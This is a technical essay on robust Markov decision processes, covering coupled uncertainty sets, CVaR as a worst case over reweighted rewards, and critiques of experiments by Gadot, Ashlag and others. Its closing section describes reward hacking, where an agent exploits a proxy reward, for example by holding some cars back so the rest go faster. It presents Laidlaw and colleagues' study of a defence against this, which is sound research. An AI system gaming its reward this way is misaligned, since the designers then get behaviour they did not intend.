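Grand-Clément adapts an argument by Goh and colleagues to prove that evaluating even a fixed policy can then be NP-hard. The argument uses a network of n states in which the agent has only one action and earns 1 whenever it is in its home state. The adversary sets the transition probabilities along the links to keep the agent away from home for as long as possible, subject to the condition that the probabilities of entering each state add up to 1.

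The condition on entries limits the average time between visits home to n steps. For a given average, discounting makes the return lowest when the visits are evenly spaced. The return therefore cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and the adversary can reach this limit only if some route passes through every state exactly once before returning home. An efficient way to find the worst-case return would also decide whether a network contains such a route. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, for which no efficient general algorithm is known.

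This proof depends on the coupling. Without the condition on entries, the adversary could choose each state's transition probabilities independently, and the robust Bellman recursion would find the worst case.

Stationary policies may also no longer be enough, because the agent can learn about the transitions by observing where its actions lead. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent does not know which is which. It faces this choice every second step. With γ = 0.8, the best stationary policy guarantees 1.11. An agent that picks at random once, sees where it lands and then always takes the better action guarantees 1.82.

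When rewards and transitions are both uncertain, even an s-rectangular set can make the problem hard. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general if rewards can depend on the next state. The expected reward of a step then involves the product of two unknowns, the probability of reaching a state and the reward for reaching it. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, this product disappears, and the recursion solves the problem for convex and compact s-rectangular sets. But the rewards must be rectangular too, so a planner who is also unsure of the transitions cannot simply keep a coupled reward set and use the occupancy program.

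Methods for coupled transition sets therefore give up either speed or accuracy, or restrict the shape of the set. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) offers two ways to evaluate a policy, a slow randomised search that finds the true worst case and a faster gradient method whose error depends on how far the set is from rectangular. The paper also gives an actor-critic algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best in O(1/ε⁴) iterations.

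Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets*, restrict the shape of the uncertainty set instead. They note that evaluating a policy on a general coupled set is NP-hard, even approximately, but show that sets bounded by an Lp norm have enough structure to avoid this difficulty. For the L1 norm, they give what they describe as the first polynomial-time algorithm for evaluating a policy against a coupled set of transitions.

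## How worst-case return and CVaR are related

A worst-case planner treats every reward function in the uncertainty set alike, however unlikely it is. A designer who knows which reward functions are more likely can maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead. Maximising CVaR is the same as planning for the worst case over a particular coupled set.

### The average of the worst 5%

Suppose we draw 1,000 reward functions from a distribution and calculate a policy's expected return under each one. The CVaR at 5% is the average of the 50 lowest returns. The value at risk (VaR) at 5% is the highest of these 50.

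Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer CVaR to VaR because VaR ignores how bad the returns below its cutoff are. With VaR, the risk of a sum can also exceed the sum of the separate risks, which cannot happen with CVaR. For example, suppose that two rewards each have an independent 4% chance of being 100 below their nominal value. At the 5% level, the VaR of each is the nominal value, because the chance of a fall is less than 5%. But at least one of them falls in 7.8% of cases, so the VaR of the total is 100 below nominal, and adding the separate VaRs misses this loss. The separate CVaRs are each 80 below nominal, so their sum allows for a loss of 160, which more than covers the total's CVaR loss of about 103.

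### Reward functions and runs

In reinforcement learning, CVaR often means the average return over the worst 5% of runs under a single known reward function. CVaR over reward functions instead averages the return over runs for each reward function, then averages those results over the worst reward functions.

The CVaR of expected return over uncertain rewards can differ widely from the CVaR of return over individual runs. Action A leads with equal chance to a state worth 1 + u or a state worth 1 − u. Its expected return is 1 for every u, so its CVaR over any distribution of u is also 1. But if u is 0.8, half of all runs end in the state worth 0.2, and the CVaR over runs is 0.2.

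CVaR over reward functions depends only on the policy's occupancy measure, but CVaR over runs can differ between policies with the same occupancy measure. For example, one policy for the warehouse robot stays with probability 3/4 at every step. Another chooses once, at the start, either to move immediately, with probability 5/8, or to stay forever. These policies have the same occupancy measure, so both earn 10 on average under client A's reward. The second policy earns nothing in 3/8 of its runs, so its CVaR at 5% over runs is 0, while the first policy's is 0.99. A planner can therefore use the occupancy-based methods to optimise CVaR over reward functions, but not CVaR over runs.

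### Gaussian rewards and the ellipsoid

Suppose the rewards have a joint normal distribution with mean R0 and covariance matrix Σ. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so it is also normal, with the nominal return as its mean and √(dᵀΣd) as its standard deviation. To find its CVaR, we only need the average of a standard normal variable Z below its 5% quantile, which is −1.645. If φ is the density of Z, the integral of zφ(z) up to a point is minus the density at that point, so

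E[Z | Z ≤ −1.645] = −φ(1.645) / 0.05 = −0.1031 / 0.05 ≈ −2.063

and therefore

CVaR at 5% = nominal return − 2.063 √(dᵀΣd)

The penalty for the ellipsoid xᵀΣ⁻¹x ≤ α² is α√(dᵀΣd). If the rewards are Gaussian with covariance Σ, CVaR at 5% therefore equals the robust return over the ellipsoid with α = 2.063.

This ellipsoid is a coupled set even when the errors are independent. If the errors all have the same standard deviation σ, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius 2.063σ. If their standard deviations differ, it is stretched along the coordinate axes but is still not a box.

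Suppose the warehouse robot's three rewards have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The CVaR is 9.69 for always staying, 7.49 for moving at once, and 10.93 for staying with probability 3/4. The best policy stays with probability 0.86 and has a CVaR of 11.36.

The ellipsoid is much smaller than a region likely to contain the true reward function. With ten independent rewards, it contains the true reward function only 6.5% of the time. But a policy's true return is still at least its CVaR in 98% of cases, however many rewards there are, because errors in the individual rewards partly cancel.

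### CVaR as a worst case over reweighted rewards

The link between CVaR and worst-case return also holds when returns are not normally distributed. An ordinary average over 1,000 sampled reward functions gives each a weight of 1/1,000. Suppose an adversary can change the weights, as long as they still sum to 1 and none exceeds 1/50. To make the average return as low as possible, it puts the full 1/50 on each of the 50 reward functions with the lowest returns, and the resulting average is the CVaR at 5%.

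Because the return is linear in the reward, averaging the returns gives the same number as averaging the reward functions first:

Σᵢ qᵢ × (return under Rᵢ) = return under Σᵢ qᵢRᵢ

CVaR is therefore the robust return over the set of all averages Σᵢ qᵢRᵢ with weights qᵢ between 0 and 1/50. This set is convex and does not change with the policy, so the general results for convex reward sets apply, including the result that some stationary policy always achieves the highest CVaR. For a continuous distribution, the adversary can make any reward function up to 20 times as likely as before. If the distribution is normal, the averages the adversary can reach form the ellipsoid of radius 2.063.

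Every member of the set is a weighted average of possible reward functions, so CVaR is never below the worst case over those functions. The CVaR level, here 5%, determines the size of the set. At 100%, the adversary cannot change the weights, so the set contains only the mean reward function. At 0.1%, the adversary can put all the weight on one of the 1,000 samples, so CVaR equals the worst-case return over the samples.

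For the warehouse robot, suppose client A has a probability of 2% and client B has 98%. The adversary can raise client A's weight to at most 40%. Always staying earns 0 with client A and 20 with client B, so its CVaR is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12. Staying with probability 3/4 earns 10 with either client, so its CVaR is 10. Under CVaR, the robot should therefore always stay, although that policy's worst-case return is 0. If client A's probability rises above 2.5%, the adversary can give client A more than half the weight, and staying with probability 3/4 becomes the best policy.

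The same reasoning applies when the designer knows only the mean and covariance of the errors. Let w be the factor by which the adversary multiplies each reward function's probability. It lies between 0 and 20 and averages 1. Since w² is at most 20w, the average of w² is at most 20, so the variance of w is at most 19. The adversary changes the mean return by the covariance between w and the return, so it can lower the mean by at most √19, or about 4.36, standard deviations of the return. A return that is √19 standard deviations below its mean in 5% of cases and slightly above it in the rest reaches this limit. Protecting against every distribution with the same mean and covariance therefore gives an ellipsoid of the same shape with a radius of 4.36, about twice the Gaussian radius.

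*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) relaxes the assumption of normal errors in three other ways, using sets of distributions defined by their moments, by a statistical divergence from a nominal distribution, or by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The paper compares policies for each kind of set with policies that assume normal rewards, in a problem where a factory owner does not know the cost of maintaining a machine.

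### Adding up the CVaR of each reward

A designer could also build an (s,a)-rectangular set by letting each reward fall as low as its own CVaR at 5%. If the errors are normal with standard deviations σ(s, a), the worst-case return is then the nominal return minus 2.063 Σ σ(s, a) d(s, a).

Adding up the CVaRs of the individual rewards gives a lower bound on the CVaR of the whole return. When we compute the CVaR of the whole return, the adversary must use one set of weights for all the rewards. When we compute the CVaRs separately, it can choose different weights for each reward, which can lower the total but never raise it. The separate CVaRs form the lowest corner of the (s,a)-rectangular hull of the reweighted average rewards.

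The test for when a rectangular hull is exact therefore also applies to CVaR. The separate CVaRs add up to the CVaR of the total return if the same weights minimise the weighted average of each reward the policy visits. At the 5% level, this means that the worst 5% of cases for one reward are also the worst 5% for the others.

Normal errors meet this condition only if they are perfectly correlated. Suppose a policy visits ten states once each, every error has a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of errors has the same correlation.

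| Correlation | Loss allowed for by the true CVaR | Loss from adding separate CVaRs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.52 | 20.63 |
| 0.5 | 15.30 | 20.63 |
| 0.9 | 19.68 | 20.63 |
| 1 | 20.63 | 20.63 |

The rectangular figure is more than three times too large when errors are independent, but only 5% too large when their correlation is 0.9. A designer who expects most of the error to come from a shared source therefore loses little by using it.

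For other distributions, the errors need to move together only in the tail. Suppose a fault in the reward model lowers every reward by 10 in 5% of cases, and every reward also has an independent error of at most 1. The faulty cases are the worst 5% for every reward, so the separate CVaRs add up to exactly the CVaR of the total, even though the errors are independent in the other 95% of cases.

### Why the lowest sample is a poor score

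A tester who has sampled 1,000 reward functions could report a policy's lowest sampled return instead of its CVaR. With normal errors, that minimum is a poor substitute for the worst case, because the errors have no lower limit. Over the full range of possible errors, every policy that visits an uncertain reward has a robust return of minus infinity.

When returns are normally distributed, the lowest return in a sample tends to fall without limit as the sample grows. On average it lies 2.51 standard deviations below the mean for 100 draws, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. CVaR at 5% stays close to 2.06 standard deviations below the mean at all three sample sizes.

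The lowest return is also noisier than the average of the lowest 50 because it depends on a single sample. Across repeated experiments of 1,000 draws each, the lowest return typically varies by about 0.35 standard deviations of the return, and the average of the lowest 50 by about 0.08. Testing two policies on the same draws removes some of this noise from the comparison, but only to the extent that the same reward functions give both policies low returns.

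The two scores can also rank policies differently. Suppose one policy has a mean return of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Score | Mean 10, standard deviation 2 | Mean 7.5, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 5% | 5.87 | 5.44 |
| Expected lowest of 50 draws | 5.50 | 5.25 |
| Expected lowest of 100 draws | 4.98 | 4.99 |
| Expected lowest of 1,000 draws | 3.52 | 4.26 |

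Each score is the mean minus some multiple of the standard deviation. The first policy scores higher if the multiple is below 2.5, and the second scores higher if it is above. A tester who ranks policies by their lowest return can therefore reverse the ranking by drawing more samples.

Both rankings describe a real difference between the policies. Each policy has a 0.6% chance of returning less than 5. The first is more likely to fall below any lower threshold, and the second is more likely to fall below any higher one. A designer who can't tolerate a return below 4 should choose the second policy, even though its CVaR at 5% is lower. But that designer can express this preference by using CVaR at 1% or less, so that the choice doesn't depend on the number of test samples. Gadot and colleagues use CVaR at 5% when they test their robust policies on 1,000 sampled reward functions.

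### Optimising a percentile

When a model's parameters are only estimates, a policy can perform differently from what its designer expects. To address this, Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, use a percentile criterion, which maximises the return that a policy reaches with a chosen probability. At 95%, this is the same as maximising VaR at 5%. Their earlier paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007), describes the criterion as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of an uncertain MDP.

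If rewards are normally distributed, the 5th percentile of the return is the nominal return minus 1.645√(dᵀΣd). Maximizing it is therefore a worst-case problem over an ellipsoid, which a planner can solve as a second-order cone program. Under the same assumption, CVaR at 5% subtracts a larger multiple of √(dᵀΣd) and equals VaR at 1.96%.

For general distributions, the percentile criterion is much harder to optimise, and *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that the problem is NP-hard. With 1,000 sampled reward functions, the planner has to choose which 50 to ignore, and there are roughly 10⁸⁵ ways to do so. CVaR avoids this difficulty because it accounts for how low those 50 returns are, which makes the problem convex.

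Delage and Mannor's experiments include a machine replacement problem that later papers have copied. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) describes it as a factory with many machines that all follow the same MDP. CVaR over reward functions suits this problem because chance variation averages out across the machines, but a wrong estimate of the cost of a breakdown affects all of them.

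A simplified version with one decision shows how the percentile changes the policy. Suppose repairing a machine costs 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and leaving it alone costs 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The two costs are normally distributed and independent, and each is the same for every machine. The factory chooses what share of its machines to leave alone.

| Percentile | Best share to leave alone | Return per machine at that percentile |
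|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | −8.00 |
| 20% | 45% | −10.88 |
| 5% | 31% | −12.43 |
| 1% | 28% | −13.68 |

At the 50th percentile, only the average cost matters, and the factory repairs nothing. At lower percentiles, it repairs most but not all of the machines, so that its total cost does not depend on just one uncertain estimate. A rectangular planner that subtracts 1.645 standard deviations from each reward would repair every machine, with a 5th percentile of −13.29, which is worse than the mixed policy's −12.43.

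*Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) tests a larger problem of this kind, with 50 machine states, two actions (repair or not repair), deterministic transitions, a discount factor of 0.8 and normally distributed rewards. The paper compares a nominal, a robust and a distributionally robust strategy over 10,000 runs. In a second experiment, the reward for not repairing the machine in its last state follows a mixture of normal distributions, so the mean and standard deviation no longer fully describe the risk.

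The 2023 paper compares five planning models using data instead of a known distribution. A model that combines expected and worst-case performance did at least as well as the better of a percentile model and a distributionally robust model on every measure the paper used, including VaR at 5% and 10%. This suggests that a planner can improve returns in the tail without giving up much average return, although the combined model also allows for errors in the distribution itself.

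### Optimising CVaR from samples

Brown and colleagues optimise CVaR directly for imitation learning, where an agent infers the reward from demonstrations. Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, so they draw samples from a probability distribution over reward functions. With 1,000 equally likely samples and a tail of 5%, the planner solves

maximise t − (1/50) Σ zᵢ
subject to zᵢ ≥ t − (return under Rᵢ) and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and the balance conditions

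In the worst-case program for a finite list of reward functions, t cannot exceed any of the returns. In the CVaR program, t can exceed some of them, but the objective subtracts 1/50 of each shortfall. Raising t by 1 adds 1 to the objective and subtracts 1/50 for each sampled return below t, so the objective increases until 50 returns are below t. At that point, it equals the average of the 50 lowest returns.

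This is a linear program, and Brown and colleagues note that it does not assume rectangularity. The reward samples can be correlated in any way, including the way they are in their own reward model, where each reward is a weighted sum of observable features. They report that the method solves problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, once the reward samples are available.

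The full objective is λ times the mean return plus (1 − λ) times CVaR. For normal rewards, including the mean shrinks the ellipsoid's radius from 2.063 to 2.063(1 − λ). Choosing λ therefore amounts to choosing the radius in a robust problem.

Brown and colleagues' first experiment is another machine replacement problem, with four states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution, which has a low average but a long tail of high costs, and the tail grows as the machine ages. The cost of replacing parts is normally distributed. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and optimised for the worst 1%, or 20 samples. With λ = 1, the best policy never repaired the machine. With λ = 0, it sometimes repaired the machine in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. Values of λ in between produced policies with a slightly lower average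 return than at λ = 1 but a much better CVaR.

In the second experiment, an agent crosses a grid of white and red cells to reach an exit. It learns from one demonstration, which visits only white cells and does not cover the top right of the grid, where a shortcut leads through red cells. The penalty for entering red cells is unknown to the agent. Brown and colleagues again used 2,000 samples, with a tail of 5%, and compared their method with LPAL, which plans for the worst case, and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is risk-neutral.

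LPAL always avoided red cells, but it often took a long time to reach the exit because it tried to match the demonstrator's visits too closely. Both versions of the CVaR method did considerably better than the two alternatives. Some of this advantage comes from the evaluation, since Brown and colleagues scored the policies on the same distribution that their method optimises. The comparison also does not test rectangularity. LPAL's adversary acts through features that many cells share, so its worst case is already coupled across cells and rectangularity does not explain its caution.

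With λ = 0, the two versions of the CVaR method took different routes. The first, which maximises the CVaR of the return, took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also have low rewards and a longer route would visit more of them. The second maximises the CVaR of the difference between the agent's return and the demonstrator's. It avoided red cells completely, because entering one could make the agent do much worse than a demonstrator who never entered one.

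Measuring returns against a demonstrator also changes when a rectangular set is exact. If d_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, the difference in return depends on d − d_E, which is negative wherever the demonstrator visits more often than the agent. A rectangular adversary now raises the rewards in those places and lowers them elsewhere. Suppose the errors in the warehouse robot's rewards are all equal, with a standard deviation of 1, and the demonstrator stays in the sorting room with probability 3/4. Equal errors make the rectangular set exact for the robot's return alone, but far too pessimistic for the difference if the robot always stays. The common error then cancels out of the difference, because both policies have 5 discounted visits in total, but adding up separate CVaRs would still subtract 12.9.

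Both experiments are small, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from the reward distribution is often the harder part, since the usual method solves an MDP repeatedly. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to policy gradient methods and offers entropic risk as an alternative because, unlike CVaR, it is differentiable everywhere. For normal rewards, entropic risk subtracts a multiple of the variance dᵀΣd instead of the standard deviation, so doubling every error quadruples the amount subtracted.

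Researchers are now also interested in using CVaR with rewards learned from human feedback. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CVaR objectives over ensembles of reward models as a way to make agents reliable when the learned rewards are noisy. The paper's own algorithm addresses uncertain transitions, mainly with (s,a)-rectangular sets.

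## Tests of robust policies on perturbed rewards

Researchers test whether coupling matters in problems not designed to show it by training policies on a nominal reward and scoring them on perturbed ones. Gadot and colleagues ran such tests on small random MDPs and on two simulated control tasks. Only the tests on random MDPs included a rectangular method, so they provide the only experimental support for the claim in the paper's abstract that coupled policies behave less conservatively than rectangular ones.

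### Random problems with correlated errors

Gadot and colleagues generated MDPs with 5, 10 and 15 states, five actions per state and a discount factor of 0.99. They drew the transition probabilities, the starting distribution and the nominal reward from uniform distributions, and list a single random seed. They also drew a covariance matrix with nonzero entries off the diagonal, so the reward errors of different state-action pairs were correlated. They gave the planner the transition probabilities and the nominal reward but not the covariance matrix.

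The experiment compared two policies, one trained against an s-rectangular set with a Euclidean radius of α in every state, and the other against a coupled Euclidean ball with a radius of α for the whole reward function. Both methods used policy gradient with known transitions. Each policy's CVaR at 5% was then computed over 1,000 reward functions drawn from a normal distribution centred on the nominal reward, and the experiment was repeated for a range of α.

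Gadot and colleagues plot CVaR against α but give no table of values. They report that the coupled policy performed better in the tail and that its score was less sensitive to a wrong choice of α. They conclude that a rectangular set can "significantly reduce the worst-case performance".

### Why equal radii are misleading

At the same α, the s-rectangular set is the hull of the coupled ball, so the rectangular planner faces a stronger adversary at every point on the horizontal axis. This difference alone can produce both reported results.

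Suppose there are 15 states, which the agent visits equally often whatever it does, and γ is 0.99. In each state, one of the five actions has a nominal reward of 1 and the other four have 0. The errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the 5% CVaR of the policy each method produces.

| Radius α | s-rectangular policy | Coupled policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
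| 2 | 13.4 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 41.6 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 12.8 |

Both methods have the same best score, 46.7, and the rectangular method at any radius α chooses the same policy as the coupled method at √15 (about 3.87) times that radius. The coupled method would look better and much more stable on a plot only because the two methods scale α differently.

The random MDPs may resemble this example. If the transition probabilities are uniform random numbers scaled to sum to 1, every action can lead to every state, and the agent has little control over where it goes. With 15 states, an agent that always picks the action most likely to lead to one particular state would spend only about 11% of its time there, compared with 6.7% if it spent equal time in every state. Scale could therefore largely explain why the coupled policy is more stable.

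A fairer comparison gives each method its own best α, chosen from a wide enough range. For the warehouse robot with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the s-rectangular policy has a CVaR of 9.69 at every radius up to 4, while the coupled policy reaches 11.36 at a radius of 2.06. An experimenter who stopped at 4 would conclude that the rectangular method was worse. But at a radius of about 5.1, the rectangular method produces the same policy as the coupled method, with the same CVaR of 11.36.

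In other problems, no choice of α corrects for the wrong shape of uncertainty set. Suppose an agent can go to a state worth 12 or, with equal chance, to one of two states worth 10 each. The three values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3, and we ignore discounting. If the radius is the same for all three states, the rectangular penalty is α wherever the agent goes, so the planner picks the state worth 12 at every α and has a CVaR of 5.81. With the right radius, a coupled planner picks the other option 54% of the time and has a CVaR of 7.22, because it divides its visits among states whose errors partly cancel.

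The gap between the highest points of the two curves would therefore measure how much the rectangular shape reduces performance in the random MDPs. Gadot and colleagues do not state the size of that gap.

### A score that favours coupled sets

CVaR under normal errors is a worst case over an ellipsoid, so the test scores both policies by their robust return over a coupled set. If the errors were independent with equal variances, the ellipsoid would be a ball, and the coupled method with the right radius would find the policy with the highest possible score.

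The covariance matrix in the experiment was not diagonal, so the ball had the wrong shape, but this may have mattered little. Suppose every error has a standard deviation of σ and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the return is then

σ² [ρ (Σ d(s, a))² + (1 − ρ) ‖d‖₂²]

Discounted visits always sum to 100 when γ is 0.99, so the first term is the same for every policy. The policies' risks differ only because ‖d‖₂ differs, and with the right radius, the ball still gives the best possible policy.

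However, robust planning has less to gain when the errors are highly correlated. With 15 states and σ = 1, moving from one fixed action per state to an even spread over all 75 state-action pairs reduces the CVaR penalty by 29.4 if the errors are independent, but by only 1.6 if their correlation is 0.75. The result therefore depends on how the covariance matrix is generated. One common method multiplies a matrix of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 by its transpose, which gives correlations of about 0.75. Gadot and colleagues give the details of their own method only in their code.

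The experiment used CVaR instead of the lowest sampled return to avoid outliers, which is reasonable with normal errors. This choice probably did not decide the outcome of the comparison. Scoring by the lowest of 1,000 draws would favour more cautious policies, but it would still penalise the same standard deviation. The experiment does not test the literal worst case, although both methods optimise for it.

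The experiment also has no (s,a)-rectangular baseline. With equal radii, this baseline would add nothing because it always returns the nominal policy, whose score both curves already show at α = 0. A more informative baseline would set each pair's radius in proportion to the standard deviation of its reward. Its policy would avoid the least certain rewards, which neither tested method can do because their radii don't depend on how uncertain each reward is. This baseline would need the standard deviations, so a fair test would give them to the other methods too.

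Finally, one seed provides only one random problem of each size. Drawing 1,000 reward functions reduces the sampling error in each policy's score but does not show how often the coupled policy would win in other MDPs.

### What a decisive test would include

A decisive test would compare the methods on hundreds of random MDPs and report the difference in each one. Some of the MDPs would have corridors or separate regions, so that the agent's actions strongly affect where it spends its time. The experimenters would choose each method's radius on one sample of reward functions and score the policies on another, so that no method could benefit from tuning on the test rewards.

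When the errors are normal, a formula gives the exact CVaR, so the final score doesn't require sampling. A cone program can also find the highest CVaR any policy can reach, which would show how much of the possible improvement each method achieves. Solving the two robust problems exactly, instead of by policy gradient, would ensure that neither method lost because its training had not converged.

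The test should also vary the correlation between the true reward errors, from strongly negative to strongly positive, to show when the ball stops being a good approximation. A bounded set, such as a finite list of reward functions, would let the experimenters report the literal worst case. They should also include a truly rectangular set, where the rectangular method ought to do better. They should report average returns as well, because a less conservative method should give up less of the average for the same protection, and CVaR alone cannot show this.

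*Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) uses part of this design for uncertain transitions. It compares a policy for an s-rectangular set with one for an r-rectangular set, in which a few underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities. It scores both policies on 10,000 random transition models whose errors share factors and on 10,000 whose errors are independent. The table shows the average returns in a machine replacement problem, where the best nominal return is 100 and each probability can be wrong by up to 0.09.

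| Errors in the test models | r-rectangular policy | s-rectangular policy |
|---|---|---|
| Common factors | 99.86 | 97.69 |
| Independent | 97.55 | 95.79 |

The r-rectangular policy was identical to the nominal policy, so its higher average return shows that robustness lowered the average return in this problem. It did better even when the errors did not have the structure it was designed for. Goyal and Grand-Clément report each robust policy's worst case only over its own uncertainty set. The worst-case return was 86.62 for the s-rectangular policy, compared with 85.46 for the nominal policy.

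The two sets also differed in size, and the comparison provides little evidence about coupling. Rewards in this problem do not depend on the next state, so the r-rectangular set gives the same worst-case returns as its (s,a)-rectangular hull. Both planners therefore in effect planned against a rectangular set.

### Mountain car and ant

Gadot and colleagues tested the sample-based version of their method on two standard control tasks. In Mountain Car Continuous, a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of the right-hand hill, and each acceleration a reduces the reward by 0.1a². In Ant-v3, a four-legged robot applies torques to eight joints and receives reward for moving forward.

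Each task has an added penalty that applies only within a certain range. The car loses an extra 0.5a² of reward if the size of its acceleration a is within the range. The ant loses y² if its sideways distance y from the centre line is within the range. The range was fixed in training and varied in testing.

| | Mountain car | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty range in training | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty range in testing | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
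| Training steps | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Robustness radius α | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Gadot and colleagues compared a baseline, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with a robust method, PPO with the frequency penalty, and with domain randomisation, which varies the reward during training so that the agent can handle similar changes later. PPO is a widely used policy gradient algorithm, and all three methods used the same published PPO settings. They trained each method with 10 random seeds and reported the mean return with a 95% confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results.

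They report that their method outperformed PPO and domain randomisation in both tasks when the test range was far from the training range. Domain randomisation had the advantage of training on ranges drawn uniformly from the test perturbations, while the robust method trained only on the nominal reward. This suggests that a frequency penalty can help an agent cope with reward changes it has never encountered.

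None of the three methods plans against a rectangular set, so the results provide no evidence about how much doing so reduces performance. Adding a rectangular planner would not have shown this either. Widening the range never raises the reward for any state and action, so the widest range gives the lowest reward everywhere. The reward function for the widest range is in the test set, so the set's (s,a)-rectangular hull gives the correct worst case for every policy.

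Another problem with the mountain car test is that it cannot show which policy is best protected against a fall in reward. In the standard version of the task, accelerations lie between −1 and 1, so a range of 1 already penalises every acceleration. Ranges from 1 to 2 then give exactly the training reward, and smaller ranges only remove penalties. The training reward is therefore the worst case, and the test can only show which policy gains most when penalties are removed.

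The ant test includes harmful changes. An ant that runs 2 units from the centre line receives no penalty when the range is 1, but it is penalised 4 per step when the range is 4. An ant that stays exactly on the centre line receives no penalty in either case. Gadot and colleagues say the training penalty encourages the ant to leave the penalised strip quickly and then continue forward, but this behaviour is penalised when the strip is wider.

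The theoretical guarantee may not cover these changes. In a norm ball of radius 0.05, no single reward can be wrong by more than 0.05, while the widest strip can lower the ant's reward by up to 16 per step, though the two numbers may be in different units because training used normalisation. Gadot and colleagues do not show that their uncertainty set contains the test rewards, so the results are better read as a test of frequency regularisation in general than of the worst-case guarantee.

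### A gain under the nominal reward

The robust method also outperformed PPO under the nominal reward, which PPO maximises. Gadot and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem surprising and explain it by citing earlier findings that regularisation can also improve average performance.

If PPO had found the best policy for the nominal reward, no robust policy could have beaten it on that reward. So unless the difference was due to chance, the frequency penalty must have helped the agent find a better policy within the available training time. One plausible reason is that it encouraged exploration. A car that has never reached the goal can avoid the acceleration penalty by standing still, and that penalty is six times as large in training as in the original task. A penalty on frequently visited states would push the car out of the valley, so that it could discover the goal.

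Better exploration could also explain some of the gains under perturbed rewards. An agent that has learned to climb the hill will usually do better than one that has not, whatever the penalty range. Exploration could also affect the comparison with domain randomisation. Training on uniformly drawn ranges maximises the average return over those ranges, so an agent fully trained this way could do worse than the robust agent at particular ranges but not on average.

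An experimenter could separate robustness from better training by measuring how much each method's return changes between the nominal and perturbed rewards, and by training PPO for longer or giving it an exploration bonus. They could also check whether the code trained the agents with the faulty occupancy update printed in the paper.

### Moving the goal in a grid

An experiment by Ashlag and colleagues comes closer to comparing rectangular and coupled protection in deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents to cross an empty grid from the top left to a goal at the bottom right, then tested them with the goal moved to a random location. One agent had no regularisation, another had a bonus for policy entropy, and a third had a bonus for state entropy and some policy entropy. In their theory, policy entropy protects against a local adversary and state entropy against a global one.

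Ashlag and colleagues gave each method the largest regularisation weight that lowered its nominal performance by less than 5%. This matches the methods by their loss of nominal performance, which avoids the problem that equal radii mean something different for each method. They used 25 random seeds and evaluated each policy over 200 episodes.

The agent with policy entropy succeeded more often than the unregularised agent, and adding state entropy raised the success rate further, particularly when the new goal was far from the old one. This fits the prediction that spreading visits over many states protects against changes that a local method misses.

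However, the test strongly favours agents that spread out. Nothing tells the agent that the goal has moved, so it can only find the new goal by chance. Moving the goal also replaces the old task completely, whereas a designer with a slightly inaccurate reward function usually still wants the agent to do most of what the function rewards.

The benefit of state entropy also depends on having enough data to estimate it. In a separate task, in which a robot arm had to push a puck past an unexpected wall, Ashlag and colleagues varied the number of runs used for each estimate. With only four runs, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy. Performance under the original conditions hardly changed, so tests under those conditions alone would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

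## Reward errors tied together by correlation with a proxy

A norm ball limits the total size of the reward errors but doesn't account for where they come from, which designers often know something about. They may have found that a proxy reward function roughly tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour, without knowing how it behaves elsewhere. This knowledge leads to a different coupled set, in which the adversary must choose a reward function that keeps a correlation with the proxy, computed over all states together.

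### A proxy that is reliable on familiar behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study reward hacking, where an agent earns a high proxy reward through behaviour its designer did not want. They define it relative to a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if their correlation coefficient is r > 0 over the state-action pairs the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

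For example, the average speed of cars may be a good proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. If an agent held some cars back so that the rest could go faster, the correlation would still hold under the reference policy but not under the agent's policy.

Their remedy is occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which penalises a policy for visiting different state-action pairs from the reference policy. From here on, let the occupancy measures d and d_ref of the two policies sum to 1, so that a return is an average reward per step. ORPO maximises

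proxy return − λ√χ², where χ² = Σ d(s, a)² / d_ref(s, a) − 1

The χ² divergence is 0 if the two policies have the same occupancy measure. It grows quickly if the agent often visits state-action pairs that the reference policy rarely visits.

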